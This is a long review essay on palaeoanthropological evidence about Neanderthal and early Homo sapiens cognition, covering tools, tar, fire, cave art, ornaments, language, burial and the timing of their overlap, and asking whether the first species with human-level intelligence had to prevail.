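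In *Neandertal Demise*, the archaeologists Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks (2014) tried to compare Neanderthals and modern humans fairly. They reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Eight were about abilities or ways of life. According to these, Neanderthals lacked fully developed language, seldom innovated, hunted less efficiently, had worse weapons, ate too narrow a diet, did not use traps and snares, had smaller social networks, and could make only simple glues. The other three were that modern humans arrived in larger numbers, that the climate about 40,000 years ago was too cold, and that the eruption of the Toba volcano 75,000 years ago had indirect effects.

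Villa and Roebroeks compared Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Africa and south-west Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. Earlier researchers had often compared Neanderthals with the Upper Palaeolithic people of Europe, many of whom lived after the Neanderthals died out and could build on thousands of years of further invention. Villa and Roebroeks concluded that none of the eleven explanations had adequate archaeological support.

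Much of the supposed contrast between Neanderthals and modern humans came from incomplete evidence about Neanderthals. They hunted large game, but at several sites they also ate birds, rabbits, aquatic foods and plants. Neanderthals at Kebara and Amud, in Israel, kept separate areas for different activities, although some researchers had treated the organised use of living space as a modern trait, partly because of possible plant bedding at Sibudu, in South Africa. Great apes also learn to build beds. Villa and Roebroeks wrote that modern humans may have left Africa with bows or spear-throwers, but that no solid evidence supported this idea.

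Worn teeth provide a similar comparison. Many hunter-gatherers use their front teeth to hold things, such as a hide they are scraping. *Anterior tooth-use behaviors among early modern humans and Neandertals* (Krueger, Willman and colleagues, 2019) compared microscopic wear on the front teeth of 45 Neanderthals and 30 early modern humans and found no significant differences. Both groups probably clamped and grasped things with their teeth. However, samples of this size could miss a modest difference, and gripping a hide doesn't require much intelligence.

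Comparing Neanderthals with modern humans who lived at the same time could miss a later change in the brain. The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that a genetic mutation completed the modern human brain shortly before the main expansion out of Africa. If he is right, most of the modern humans in Villa and Roebroeks' comparison lived too early to have the mutation, and he would expect their archaeological remains to resemble those of Neanderthals. One problem with his idea is that the ancestors of living Africans had already begun to separate into different populations by then, so the mutation would have had to spread through all of them later.

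### Two of the eleven: innovation and glue

The argument about innovation relies on two South African styles of toolmaking, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort. Some researchers thought each lasted less than 10,000 years, which would mean that early modern humans changed their tools quickly while Neanderthals made the same ones for 200,000 years. Villa and Roebroeks responded to this argument with evidence about the dates.

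| Toolmaking style | Makers | Years ago | Approximate duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howiesons Poort, at Sibudu | Early modern humans | 64,700–61,700 | 3,000 |
| Howiesons Poort, at Diepkloof | Early modern humans | 105,000–52,500 | 52,500 |
| Post-Howiesons Poort, at Sibudu | Early modern humans | 58,500–38,600 | 19,900 |
| Mousterian of Acheulian Tradition, south-western France | Neanderthals | 70,000–40,000 | 30,000 |
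| Quina Mousterian, south-western France | Neanderthals | 73,000–40,000 | 33,000 |
| Keilmessergruppen, central Europe | Neanderthals | 80,000–50,000 | 30,000 |

The two results for the Howiesons Poort differ so much partly because researchers used different methods. At Sibudu they measured when sunlight last reached grains of sediment, and at Diepkloof when stones were last hot. If the Sibudu dates are typical, the Howiesons Poort was very brief. But the style that followed it lasted about 20,000 years, similar to the Neanderthal figures. The Neanderthal styles also varied by region and changed long before modern humans settled in Europe. So the claim that Neanderthals never changed their tools is false, although early modern humans may have changed theirs faster at times.

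The argument about glue concerns hafting, which means fixing a stone point or blade to a handle. About 70,000 years ago, people in South Africa seem to have mixed plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre, a red iron-rich mineral, and dried the mixture carefully by a fire. The archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge took complex hafting as a sign of modern thinking. According to this argument, Neanderthals only used sticky materials they found in nature.

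Neanderthals made birch tar, a glue that has to be manufactured. Villa and Roebroeks write that it forms when birch bark is heated to 340–400°C with little or no oxygen. Two flakes from Campitello, in Italy, still had tar on them after about 200,000 years. A piece of tar about 80,000 years old, from Königsaue in Germany, has a fingerprint on one side and the imprints of a stone tool and a wooden handle.

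Researchers identified the tar chemically, so the main dispute is about how hard it was to make. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and colleagues burned birch bark beside a stone and scraped usable tar off the surface, a method that needs no pit or container and that someone could have discovered by accident. In 2023 Schmidt and other colleagues compared the chemistry of the Königsaue tar with tar made by several methods, and concluded that Neanderthals had heated the bark underground, where little air could reach it. This requires several steps that the maker cannot see. The Königsaue tar is therefore better evidence of planning than the older pieces from Campitello, whose makers may have used the simpler method.

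### Making fire

Using fire is easier than making it, because people can take a burning branch from a wildfire. Until recently, the best evidence that Neanderthals could make fire was a few dozen handaxes, about 50,000 years old, from French sites. The wear on them matches the wear on tools that researchers struck against pyrite, an iron mineral that produces sparks.

*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) reports much older evidence from Barnham, in eastern England. The team found a 55 by 30 cm patch of reddened clay, with heat-shattered handaxes nearby. The clay lies above the deposits of an ice age that ended about 427,000 years ago, and the team places the site in the first half of the following warm period, more than 400,000 years ago.

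Natural processes can also redden clay, so the team used four methods to check that fire was the cause:

- Under a microscope, the red mineral haematite was spread evenly through the patch, as if it had formed there through heating. Samples from beside the patch showed no heating.
- The team repeatedly heated clay from the site and measured its magnetism. The closest match to the patch came after 12 or more heatings of four hours each, although the patch was less magnetic, so the real number is unknown.
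- The patch contained mostly heavy molecules from burned wood, which tend to stay near a fire. Lighter ones, which travel further, are more common after wildfires.
- Infrared measurements showed that parts of the clay had reached more than 750°C.

Together these results make repeated fires in one place very likely. The evidence that people lit them is two small fragments of pyrite. The team examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region, including 33,000 from around Barnham, and found no pyrite. When none of *n* randomly chosen stones is pyrite, the true share is unlikely to be more than about 3/*n*, or about one in 11,000 for 33,000 stones. People therefore probably carried the fragments to Barnham.

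One pyrite fragment came from among heated flints about 45 metres from the reddened patch. The other came from the surface of the old soil in a third area, so it may have moved. The evidence for lighting fires is therefore weaker than the evidence for tending them, though it's hard to think of another reason to carry pyrite to the site.

It is also uncertain who these people were. ExplorersWeb's *Oldest Known Fire-Making Site Discovered* notes that Barnham has produced no human remains, and that the evidence for Neanderthals comes from a site of similar age at Swanscombe. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) says only that early Neanderthals were "probably" responsible.

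Dennis Sandgathe and colleagues, by contrast, argue that some later Neanderthal groups relied on wildfires rather than lighting their own fires. At seven Middle Palaeolithic sites across Europe, they found a higher percentage of burned stone tools in layers from warmer periods than in layers from colder ones. We would expect the opposite if Neanderthals could light a fire whenever they were cold, but lightning starts more wildfires in warm conditions. Critics reply that there would still have been some wildfires in cold periods.

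Arinyo i Prats and colleagues built a mathematical model to see whether a group that relied on wildfires could have forgotten how to use them. In the model, the number of people with the skill falls exponentially until the next wildfire gives the group a chance to practise. If the number falls below one, the group has lost the skill. For most of the values they tried, the group was more likely to lose the skill than keep it, and irregular gaps between fires were the strongest cause. The model assumes that the group cannot make fire, so it shows only that Sandgathe's explanation is possible.

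The wildfire explanation doesn't require Neanderthals to have been less intelligent. The researchers credited them with the same memory as living people. The explanation is also compatible with the evidence from Barnham, since one group could have known how to make fire in England 400,000 years ago and another could have lacked the skill in France hundreds of thousands of years later.

### Stone rings and painted walls

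In Bruniquel Cave, in south-western France, somebody broke about 400 pieces from stalagmites and arranged most of them in two rings, the larger nearly 7 metres across. The rings are 336 metres from the entrance, far beyond daylight, and have traces of fire. Jacques Jaubert and colleagues reported in 2016 that they were about 176,500 years old.

The team used uranium-thorium dating. Water carries dissolved uranium into a cave but hardly any thorium, so almost all the thorium-230 in a stalagmite layer comes from uranium that has slowly decayed since the layer formed. The builders must have broken each piece after its outermost layer formed and before new mineral grew over the break, so they built the structure between the dates of those two layers.

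Few researchers dispute the age. Neanderthals were the only people known to have lived in Europe at that time, so they probably built the rings, although the rings contain no human bones. Nobody knows what the rings were for. Krueger and colleagues list building such structures among the evidence that Neanderthals were capable of symbolic behaviour, but a shelter or a store could also be circular. The builders certainly needed light, a plan of some sort, and probably several people to move more than two tonnes of stone.

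The same dating method has led to a much fiercer argument about cave art. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts on red markings, including a ladder-like shape and the outline of a hand, in three Spanish caves: La Pasiega, Maltravieso and Ardales. Crust that grew on top of paint must be younger than the paint, and some of this crust formed more than 64,000 years ago, well before the earliest evidence of modern humans in Spain. If the dates and samples are sound, Neanderthals made the markings.

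Critics argue that the crusts might have lost uranium. Thorium-230 also decays, so it gradually approaches a level at which it disappears as fast as it forms. In the simplest case, the fraction of that level it has reached after *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/75,600)

because half of any thorium-230 decays in about 75,600 years. The result is 0.31 after 40,000 years and 0.45 after 65,000. If water recently washed almost a third of the uranium out of a crust 40,000 years old, the remaining uranium would make it look 65,000 years old.

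To check for this, Hoffmann's team scraped several samples from a crust, working inwards. The ages generally increased with depth, as they should if the crust had grown undisturbed. In 2020 a large group of specialists led by Randall White, still unconvinced, questioned whether some of the dated crusts covered the paint and noted that other dates for Spanish cave art are much younger. Independent dates for the same markings would help, but radiocarbon dating usually relies on charcoal, and these markings are in red mineral pigment.

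### Claws, feathers and a raven bone

Evidence for Neanderthal ornaments is more widespread. *A decorated raven bone from the Zaskalnaya VI (Kolosovskaya) Neanderthal site, Crimea* (Majkić, Evans and colleagues, 2017) lists 16 sites where cut marks on toe bones show that people removed the claws of large birds. Seven sites have similar signs that they removed feathers. The claws from Krapina, in Croatia, are 100,000 to 130,000 years old, so Neanderthals there could hardly have copied the custom from modern humans in Europe.

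Neanderthals probably didn't remove eagles' claws for food, because an eagle's foot has little meat on it. But Majkić and colleagues call the case that the claws were ornaments circumstantial, because no claw they knew of had a hole or groove for a string. Archaeologists disagree about the origin of the best-known pierced ornaments, from the Grotte du Renne in France. Some think Neanderthals invented them, others think Neanderthals were imitating modern humans, and a third group argues that the ornaments slipped down from a later layer.

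The Crimean raven bone, which is between 38,000 and 43,000 years old and has seven notches, allowed a more direct test. Under a microscope, Majkić and colleagues saw that somebody had cut the notches by moving a stone edge back and forth and had added two of them later to fill a gap, a pattern that butchery would not produce.

The team then tested how evenly the notches were spaced. People cannot see a difference of less than about 3% between two lengths, so someone who wants equal gaps will leave smaller errors uncorrected. Cutting adds further error. The researchers had nine people cut notches into turkey bones, and measured 36 sets of notches on Upper Palaeolithic objects. The spacing on the raven bone was as regular as in sets whose makers had aimed for equal gaps.

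So the maker cared how the notches looked, but they may not have stood for anything. The researchers accept that the notches may have had a practical purpose, such as a better grip, and people also decorate things without meaning anything by it. The date is late enough that contact with modern humans is conceivable, although this site has only Middle Palaeolithic layers.

### Working memory and missing pictures

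Wynn and Coolidge give the most specific account of what Neanderthals might have lacked. They argue that Neanderthals were experts in the way a blacksmith is, with skilled routines stored in long-term memory through years of practice, and that this let them do very difficult stonework. On this view, modern humans later became better at planning, experimenting and combining ideas because of a modest genetic increase in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, as when someone adds up prices in a shop.

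The hypothesis could explain why Neanderthals were so skilled but left relatively few inventions. Traps would be good evidence of strong working memory, because a trapper must plan for an animal that isn't there. But wood and cord rarely survive, so the absence of traps from Neanderthal sites is weak evidence that Neanderthals didn't make them. Birch tar is also inconclusive. Wynn and Coolidge could reply that anyone can learn to make tar by watching, whereas mixing gum, wax and ochre requires constant adjustment of the proportions. But people can learn a recipe by watching too. Testing the hypothesis requires a task that people could not master through practice alone and that leaves durable traces, and archaeologists have not agreed on one.

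A simpler argument is that later modern humans made far more symbolic objects, and more kinds of them. By about 40,000 years ago, people in southern Germany were carving ivory animals and making bone flutes. Archaeologists have not securely attributed any picture or carving of an animal to Neanderthals. Villa and Roebroeks accept that pigments, symbolic objects and specialised bone tools became much more common later, as did bladelets, which are stone blades less than 4 cm long. Neanderthals at Combe Grenal, in France, made bladelets about 60,000 years ago, but bladelets were only 5% of the stone tools and waste there.

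The behavioural difference is real, and the museum researcher Chris Stringer gives it some weight. According to *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, he thinks recent finds have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The article also criticises researchers who keep looking for small differences because they assume the survivors must have been superior.

However, the frequency of such finds is a poor guide to individual ability, because a larger population leaves more objects and customs can spread without any change in the brain. *Homo sapiens* also left no known animal pictures during its first 200,000 years, so if missing pictures are evidence of low intelligence, the same reasoning applies to those early modern humans.

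### Did Neanderthals have language?

Language would matter more than any tool, because people who can describe a plan don't have to demonstrate it. Dediu and Levinson argue in *On the antiquity of language* (2013) that something like modern language already existed in the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, about half a million years ago. They think Neanderthals had modern speech, a vocabulary and some system for combining words.

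Part of Dediu and Levinson's evidence is genetic. Damage to the gene FOXP2 can cause severe speech problems, and Neanderthals had the same two changes in its protein that distinguish living people from chimpanzees. Most living people differ from Neanderthals in a nearby stretch of DNA that helps to control the gene, but about 10% of present-day Africans have the Neanderthal version and speak normally. Dediu and Levinson accept that all their evidence is circumstantial, and that modern humans may have had larger vocabularies, faster speech or more complex grammar.

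Hauser, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *The mystery of language evolution*, think that no such conclusion is possible yet. They consider the core of language to be the ability to build endlessly many sentences by placing phrases inside phrases. In "Instinctively, eagles that eat swim", the word "instinctively" describes "swim", although "eat" is closer to it. Listeners understand this from the sentence's structure, not from the order of the words. They argue that neither fossils nor artefacts show whether early humans could build sentences this way.

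The two sides partly disagree about what counts as language. Even proof that Neanderthals could pronounce every English sound would not satisfy Hauser and colleagues, who care about grammar. Noam Chomsky, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued that there were no languages until a genetic change rewired the brain of a single individual. But the group's scepticism about inferring grammar from artefacts applies equally to using artefacts to show that Neanderthals lacked it.

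Some researchers nevertheless infer language from beads. They must assume that people wore the shells, that the shells had a shared meaning, and that people needed full language to pass that meaning on. If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before, the whole argument would have a 51% chance. Majkić and colleagues instead point to interbreeding. They think the children would probably not have been socially accepted if one group had no language. DNA shows that some of these children survived and had descendants, but not how their parents communicated.

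### Burial and the small brain of *Homo naledi*

Archaeologists have long treated burial as a sign of a complex mind, and many think Neanderthals buried some of their dead. Others argue that in several of these cases, the bodies lay in natural hollows until sediment covered them.

*Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi*, by Berger, Makhubela and colleagues, makes the same claim for a species whose brain was less than half the size of ours. The bones come from chambers about 30 metres underground in South Africa's Rising Star cave system. In three places, some bones were still in their natural positions. From this, the team argues that sediment covered the bodies before the soft tissue had decayed. They also argue that the sediment did not slump over the bodies by itself, so their preferred explanation is burial by other members of the species.

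María Martinón-Torres and colleagues, and separately Kimberly Foecke and colleagues, published replies to the first version of the paper, arguing that the evidence did not show burial. The team then revised the paper extensively. One of the new version's two reviewers had found the earlier evidence unconvincing but was persuaded by a fuller analysis of how the bodies had decayed and the bones had moved.

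The other reviewer still wanted to know how the bodies had entered the cave. The present route is over 100 metres long and very narrow in places, so it seems unlikely that the bodies gathered there by accident. But a 2021 study, co-written by several members of the same team, proposed that *Homo naledi* had entered through the roof of another chamber, walked along a gently sloping passage and climbed a ledge about 5 metres high. If so, some individuals might have entered alive and died there. An easier entrance would not explain how sediment covered them so quickly, so the burial claim now depends mainly on whether the team has ruled out natural causes for the rapid covering.

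If *Homo naledi* did bury its dead, its small brain was enough for a practice that archaeologists otherwise know only from Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Either no threshold of brain size separates species with complex behaviour from others, or burial requires less intelligence than many archaeologists thought. Berger and colleagues do not claim that the burials had symbolic meaning, so both remain possible.

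Evidence from *Homo floresiensis*, the other small-brained species, is more modest. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* examines bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, from the species' cave on Flores. Only one of the 3,155 bones was burnt, and *Homo sapiens* probably burnt it by accident when making hearths there tens of thousands of years later. The bones provide no evidence that *Homo floresiensis* used fire in the cave, but they don't show that it was unable to.

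## Which species came first, and what happened when they met

We can't tell from skulls and tools whether Neanderthals or early modern humans were more intelligent. Dates might show which species reached human-level intelligence first, but researchers can date only bones and objects, not intelligence itself, and the oldest known example of anything shows only that it existed by then. The answer therefore depends on what we accept as evidence of human-level intelligence, and there are three serious candidates.

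### The shared ancestor, Neanderthals or *Homo sapiens*

Geneticists use the number of differences between two populations' genomes and the rate at which new mutations arise to estimate when the populations separated. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the last common ancestor of living people, Neanderthals and Denisovans lived 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. In *Fossils from the Grotte à Hominidés, Morocco, and crossroads of human evolution*, Hawks puts the split earlier, at 825,000 to 700,000 years ago, and has Neanderthals and Denisovans beginning to separate from each other about 600,000 years ago.

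If that ancestor already had human-level intelligence, all three populations inherited it and none of them was first. Since they all had it, it could not explain why one outlasted the others, just as walking on two legs could not. Dediu and Levinson argue similarly that if Neanderthals and modern humans both had language, they probably inherited it from their common ancestor.

Related lineages often evolve the same trait separately, which weakens this argument. The early Neanderthals from Sima de los Huesos, in Spain, had brains averaging about 1,230 ml, far smaller than those of later Neanderthals. Much of the growth in Neanderthal brains therefore happened after the split, and their intelligence could have increased then too.

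Fossils of the ancestor would help only a little. Hublin and colleagues describe jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a cave in Casablanca that may come from a population close to it. The fossils lie in sediments that record a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field about 773,000 years ago. Other methods gave much younger ages, including about 500,000 years for one of the hominin teeth, but the team treats the ages from teeth as minimums. Hawks would rather accept a broad range of dates than a precise date that might be wrong. The team found no braincase, so nobody knows how large these people's brains were.

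Neanderthals are the second candidate. Their oldest fossils are about 430,000 years old, and those of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. These dates show only when each lineage had become recognisable in the bones that survived. They don't make Neanderthals the older species, because the two lineages split from one ancestor and are therefore equally old.

Behaviour provides a better argument that Neanderthals came first. The people who made fire at Barnham more than 400,000 years ago were probably early Neanderthals, and Neanderthals probably built the stone rings in Bruniquel Cave about 176,500 years ago. If finds like these are enough to show human-level intelligence, Neanderthals may well have reached it first. However, the oldest known examples may be European only because archaeologists have excavated Europe much more intensively than Africa. If Neanderthals did come first,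 the claim that the first species with human-level intelligence had to dominate is false.

The claim is strongest if *Homo sapiens* reached human-level intelligence in Africa about 300,000 years ago and Neanderthals did so later or never. The first species would then also have prevailed. But *Homo sapiens* entered the territory of other hominins several times over the next 250,000 years, and for most of that time it did not replace them.

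### Early arrivals that did not last

The table lists the main encounters, or possible encounters, in western Eurasia.

| Place | Years ago | Evidence of *Homo sapiens* | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apidima, Greece (disputed) | about 210,000 | Back of one skull | A Neanderthal about 170,000 years ago |
| Misliya, Israel | 194,000–177,000 | Part of an upper jaw | No known descendants |
| Skhul and Qafzeh, Israel | about 120,000–90,000 | Many skeletons | Neanderthals in the same region by about 65,000 years ago |
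| Mandrin, France | 56,800–51,700 | One milk tooth | Neanderthals, for thousands of years |
| Ranis, Germany, and Zlatý kůň, Czechia | about 45,000 | Genomes of seven people | No known descendants |
| France and northern Spain | from about 42,500 | Mostly stone tools | Neanderthals gone by about 40,000 years ago |

The Greek find, from Apidima, is the least certain. Katerina Harvati and colleagues argued in 2019 that the rounded back of the skull identifies it as *Homo sapiens*, and that a second skull from the same block of rock belonged to a Neanderthal who lived about 40,000 years later. Other specialists doubt that so little of a skull can identify a species. *Modern human incursion into Neanderthal territories 54,000 years ago at Mandrin, France* (Slimak, Zanolli and colleagues, 2022) calls the presence of *Homo sapiens* in Greece only possible. Hublin and colleagues write that all securely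 dated *Homo sapiens* fossils older than 90,000 years come from Africa or "the gateway to Asia", which excludes Apidima but not Misliya.

DNA provides separate evidence of early meetings. In 2024 Liming Li and colleagues estimated that DNA from *Homo sapiens* entered the Neanderthal population between 250,000 and 200,000 years ago, and again between 120,000 and 100,000 years ago. Neanderthals may therefore have absorbed some of the early arrivals, the reverse of what happened later.

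Until the late 1980s, many researchers thought that Israel's Neanderthals had lived before the *Homo sapiens* of Skhul and Qafzeh and might be their ancestors. Hélène Valladas and colleagues then measured when flints from the caves had last been heated. Flints found with the Neanderthals of Kebara were about 60,000 years old, while those from Qafzeh were about 92,000 years old, so *Homo sapiens* had lived in the region before the Neanderthals.

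Neanderthals did not necessarily drive the early modern humans out. More than 20,000 years separate the best-dated remains of the two populations, so *Homo sapiens* may have died out or left long before the Neanderthals of Kebara arrived. However, a Neanderthal woman from nearby Tabun may be more than 100,000 years old, which would mean Neanderthals were also in the region earlier. The climate became somewhat cooler and wetter, which does not obviously explain why *Homo sapiens* disappeared, though a short, severe disruption would be harder to detect. The cause is unknown, but *Homo sapiens* evidently did not keep every territory it reached.

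At Mandrin, a rock shelter above the Rhône valley, the change of occupants was much faster. Slimak and colleagues found nine teeth or tooth fragments there, from at least seven people. They attributed one milk molar to *Homo sapiens* and the teeth from the layers above and below it to Neanderthals. They identified the teeth by scanning the surface where the enamel meets the dentine beneath it. The shape of this surface differs between the two populations and often survives when the top of the tooth has worn down.

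The stone tools changed in the same layer, to small, standardised points, some only a centimetre long, that closely resemble points from Ksar Akil in Lebanon. Slimak's *The three waves* (2023) puts at most one year between the previous Neanderthal occupation and the newcomers' arrival, based on soot from fires in the shelter that was trapped in mineral layers growing on its wall. The newcomers may have stayed for only about a generation. Neanderthals then returned, and their remains appear in the five layers above. *The dentition of a new adult Neanderthal individual from Grotte Mandrin, France* (Fuchs, García-Tabernero and colleagues, 2024) dates one of these later Neanderthals to between 44,500 and 42,250 years ago, at least 7,000 years after the layer with the milk molar.

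The identification of *Homo sapiens* at Mandrin depends on that one tooth. Smithsonian magazine reports that the dental specialist Shara Bailey called the case "not a slam dunk", and that the molar may have come from a Neanderthal child with unusual teeth. DNA could settle the question, but the team first tested horse remains from the site and found such poor preservation that they decided not to damage the human teeth. If the child was a Neanderthal, Neanderthals probably made the small points, and the site isn't evidence of a failed arrival.

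The evidence from Ranis and Zlatý kůň is far better because it includes complete genomes. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* identifies six people from Ranis, including a mother and her young daughter. The woman from Zlatý kůň, about 230 km away, was about as closely related to two of them as a second cousin. If the population had been large, finding relatives at two such distant sites would be very unlikely.

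The researchers also looked for long stretches of DNA that were identical in both copies of a person's genome, which occur when the parents share recent ancestors. From these, they estimated an effective population size of about 300 over the previous 50 generations. The DNA shared between the two best-preserved individuals gave a lower estimate, about 160 over the previous 15 generations. These people still had about four times the overall genetic diversity of Neanderthals, so their population had become small only recently.

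*A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* reported that the Zlatý kůň woman's population contributed to neither later Europeans nor later Asians. Another team then found signs of ancestry from that population in two people who lived in Crimea about 36,000 years ago, but the researchers who sequenced the Ranis genomes could not reproduce that result.

This population was not exceptional. Researchers have recovered genome-wide DNA from *Homo sapiens* more than 40,000 years old at six sites. Only the person from Tianyuan, in China, belonged to a population that contributed substantially to the ancestry of people living today. The populations at the other sites, in Germany, Czechia, Bulgaria, Romania and Siberia, left few descendants or none.

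These failures bear on whether the first species with human-level intelligence necessarily dominated. By 45,000 years ago *Homo sapiens* had human-level intelligence on almost any account, yet several of its populations died out. Someone could still argue that the species had to succeed eventually, but that argument depends on repeated migration rather than intelligence. If each small group of migrants had only a 10% chance of establishing itself, the chance that at least one of 20 groups would succeed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The same calculation would apply to any species that kept sending out migrants.

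### How long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped

The usual estimate of the final overlap in Europe, 2,600 to 5,400 years, comes from *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014), by a team led by Thomas Higham. The team dated the end of the Mousterian, the Middle Palaeolithic toolmaking style associated with European Neanderthals, to between 41,030 and 39,260 years ago. They compared this with the earliest dated *Homo sapiens* sites in Europe, which had tools in an Italian style called the Uluzzian. The team used about 200 samples from 40 sites, according to the University of Oxford's *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014).

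Bones this old are hard to date because they contain so little radiocarbon, about 0.4% of the original amount after 45,000 years. Contamination with 1% modern carbon raises that to about 1.4%, which makes the bone appear about 35,000 years old. Such errors made some Neanderthals seem to have survived much later than they did. The team therefore purified the bone protein before dating it, and could not confirm earlier claims of very late Neanderthals in southern Spain and Gibraltar.

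Volcanic ash provides a check that doesn't depend on radiocarbon. Villa and Roebroeks note that at two sites in southern Italy, ash from an eruption about 39,280 years ago covers tools of the Protoaurignacian, an early Upper Palaeolithic style that archaeologists attribute to *Homo sapiens*. The people who made these tools must have reached Italy before the eruption.

A larger uncertainty is who made the tools. In the Associated Press' *Neanderthals and humans had 'ample time' to mix* (2014), Roebroeks said that the overlap estimate relies heavily on stone tools that nobody has conclusively linked to particular species. For example, the tools from Ranis belong to a style found from Britain to Poland, and many archaeologists thought Neanderthals made it until DNA from the site pointed to *Homo sapiens*.

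The two populations could have shared Europe for thousands of years without being neighbours for that long. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* reports that their toolmaking styles overlapped for at least 3,300 years in the upper Danube basin but hardly at all in northern Europe. *Chronological reassessment of the Middle to Upper Paleolithic transition* dates the end of the Mousterian in Cantabria, in northern Spain, to 47,900–45,100 years ago and the arrival of the Aurignacian, which archaeologists also attribute to *Homo sapiens*, to 43,300–40,500, leaving a gap of at least 1,800 years. But another style, the Châtelperronian, appeared there after the gap, lasted from about 42,600 to 41,500 years ago and overlapped with the Aurignacian. If Neanderthals made it, the two populations may have overlapped in Cantabria after all. *The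 early Aurignacian dispersal of modern humans into westernmost Eurasia* reports that there may have been no overlap in Portugal if the dates from one Neanderthal cave are too young.

Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap between Homo sapiens and Neandertals*, applied a method from conservation science to 66 radiocarbon dates from France and northern Spain. Archaeologists are unlikely to find the very first or last trace of a population, so the method uses the spacing of the known dates to estimate when the population began or ended. Finds close together in time suggest that the true beginning or end was not far away. The researchers estimated that the Protoaurignacian began 1,400 to 2,200 years before the last Neanderthals disappeared, and 2,400 to 2,900 years before the Châtelperronian ended.

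They also used a newer correction for changes in atmospheric radiocarbon. Between about 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, radiocarbon ages changed almost twice as fast as true ages. Earlier corrections missed this, so the whole transition may have been shorter and slightly earlier than the 2014 dates suggest. But the Ranis people were in Europe at least 5,000 years before the last Neanderthals disappeared. The estimate of 2,600 to 5,400 years is therefore reasonable for the final phase, but it doesn't measure how long the two populations lived side by side.

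Neanderthals and early modern humans sometimes met. Several early modern humans in Europe had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations. But Djakovic and colleagues note that no late European Neanderthal has yet shown signs of a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. University of Oxford researchers found no evidence that the two populations lived closely together.

### Denisovans and the small species of the islands

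Much less is known about what happened further east, but genomes provide an earliest date for when ancestors of living people met Denisovans. All living populations with Denisovan ancestry also have the Neanderthal ancestry that non-Africans share. A study of the Ranis genomes dated the mixing with Neanderthals to 49,000–45,000 years ago, by adding 56–98 generations of 29 years to the age of one of the Ranis individuals. Some Denisovans must therefore have still been alive after that mixing, when they met ancestors of living people. Nobody knows how long the two populations overlapped or where most of the meetings took place.

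Denisovans also met Neanderthals. In 2018 Viviane Slon and colleagues reported the genome of a girl from Denisova Cave who had a Neanderthal mother and a Denisovan father. She lived about 90,000 years ago, and both populations survived for tens of thousands of years afterwards. So when two large-brained human populations met, one did not have to quickly replace the other.

Revised dates have removed the evidence that *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo sapiens* coexisted for long on Flores. The first researchers to describe *Homo floresiensis* thought its best-preserved skeleton was about 18,000 years old, which meant that the species had survived for tens of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* reached the region. In 2016 Thomas Sutikna and colleagues showed that the bones from the cave were 100,000 to 60,000 years old and that the species' most recent stone tools were about 50,000 years old.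 The earliest signs of *Homo sapiens* in the cave are about 46,000 years old. The timing makes replacement plausible, but no find shows that the two species met.

*Hominin Variability and Evolutionary Relationships at Guattari Cave* lists another contemporary of the Neanderthals, *Homo luzonensis*, known from a few teeth and bones from the Philippines. Its disappearance is just as poorly understood. *Homo erectus* had probably disappeared from Java by about 110,000 years ago, long before the first clear evidence of *Homo sapiens* there. Even if greater intelligence explains the end of the Neanderthals, it may have had nothing to do with the end of some other hominins.

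### Five sixths of a species' history

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and its lasting expansion across Eurasia began about 50,000 to 45,000 years ago. The share of its history that had already passed is

(300,000 − 50,000) / 300,000 = 0.83

or about five sixths. Using 45,000 years instead gives 0.85. For some 8,600 generations, *Homo sapiens* lived in a world with other humans without replacing them over any large area that we know of.

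That last qualification is necessary because the African record is sparse, and *Homo sapiens* may have displaced other hominins there much earlier. *Homo naledi*, for instance, lived at the same time as the people of Jebel Irhoud, and nobody knows why it disappeared. The starting date is also only the age of the oldest fossils. If we count from the split with Neanderthals instead, the share rises to more than nine tenths.

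Intelligence may have been essential despite the long delay, but insufficient until something else changed, such as the climate, the size of the population or what people had learned from one another. In that case, intelligence alone did not make the outcome inevitable. The claim that the cleverer species had to win eventually has no time limit, so 250,000 years of failure could not have contradicted it.

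### Did human-level intelligence arrive 50,000 years ago?

A defender of the claim can avoid the problem of the delay by arguing that human-level intelligence appeared later. Archaeologists use the term "behavioural modernity" for a set of habits that includes making art and ornaments, shaping bone into tools, and frequently inventing new techniques. Richard Klein argues that people with modern skeletons lacked the full set until about 50,000 years ago. He thinks a mutation then reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. The change need not have affected the brain's size or shape, so skulls might show no trace of it.

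The claim that the first species with human-level intelligence had to dominate is easiest to defend if *Homo sapiens* did not have a fully modern mind at first. That would explain why the species spent so long without replacing other humans, and why the people of Skhul and Qafzeh, who used the same kinds of tools as Neanderthals, had no lasting advantage over them. It would also explain why people with modern minds reached Europe and Australia within a few thousand years of leaving Africa, and why the Neanderthals soon disappeared.

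Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed the idea in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They reviewed African sites and found that blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and other supposedly late innovations had appeared tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at different times in different places. They concluded that Africans had developed modern behaviour gradually, and that the change had seemed sudden because archaeologists used Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late, as their model.

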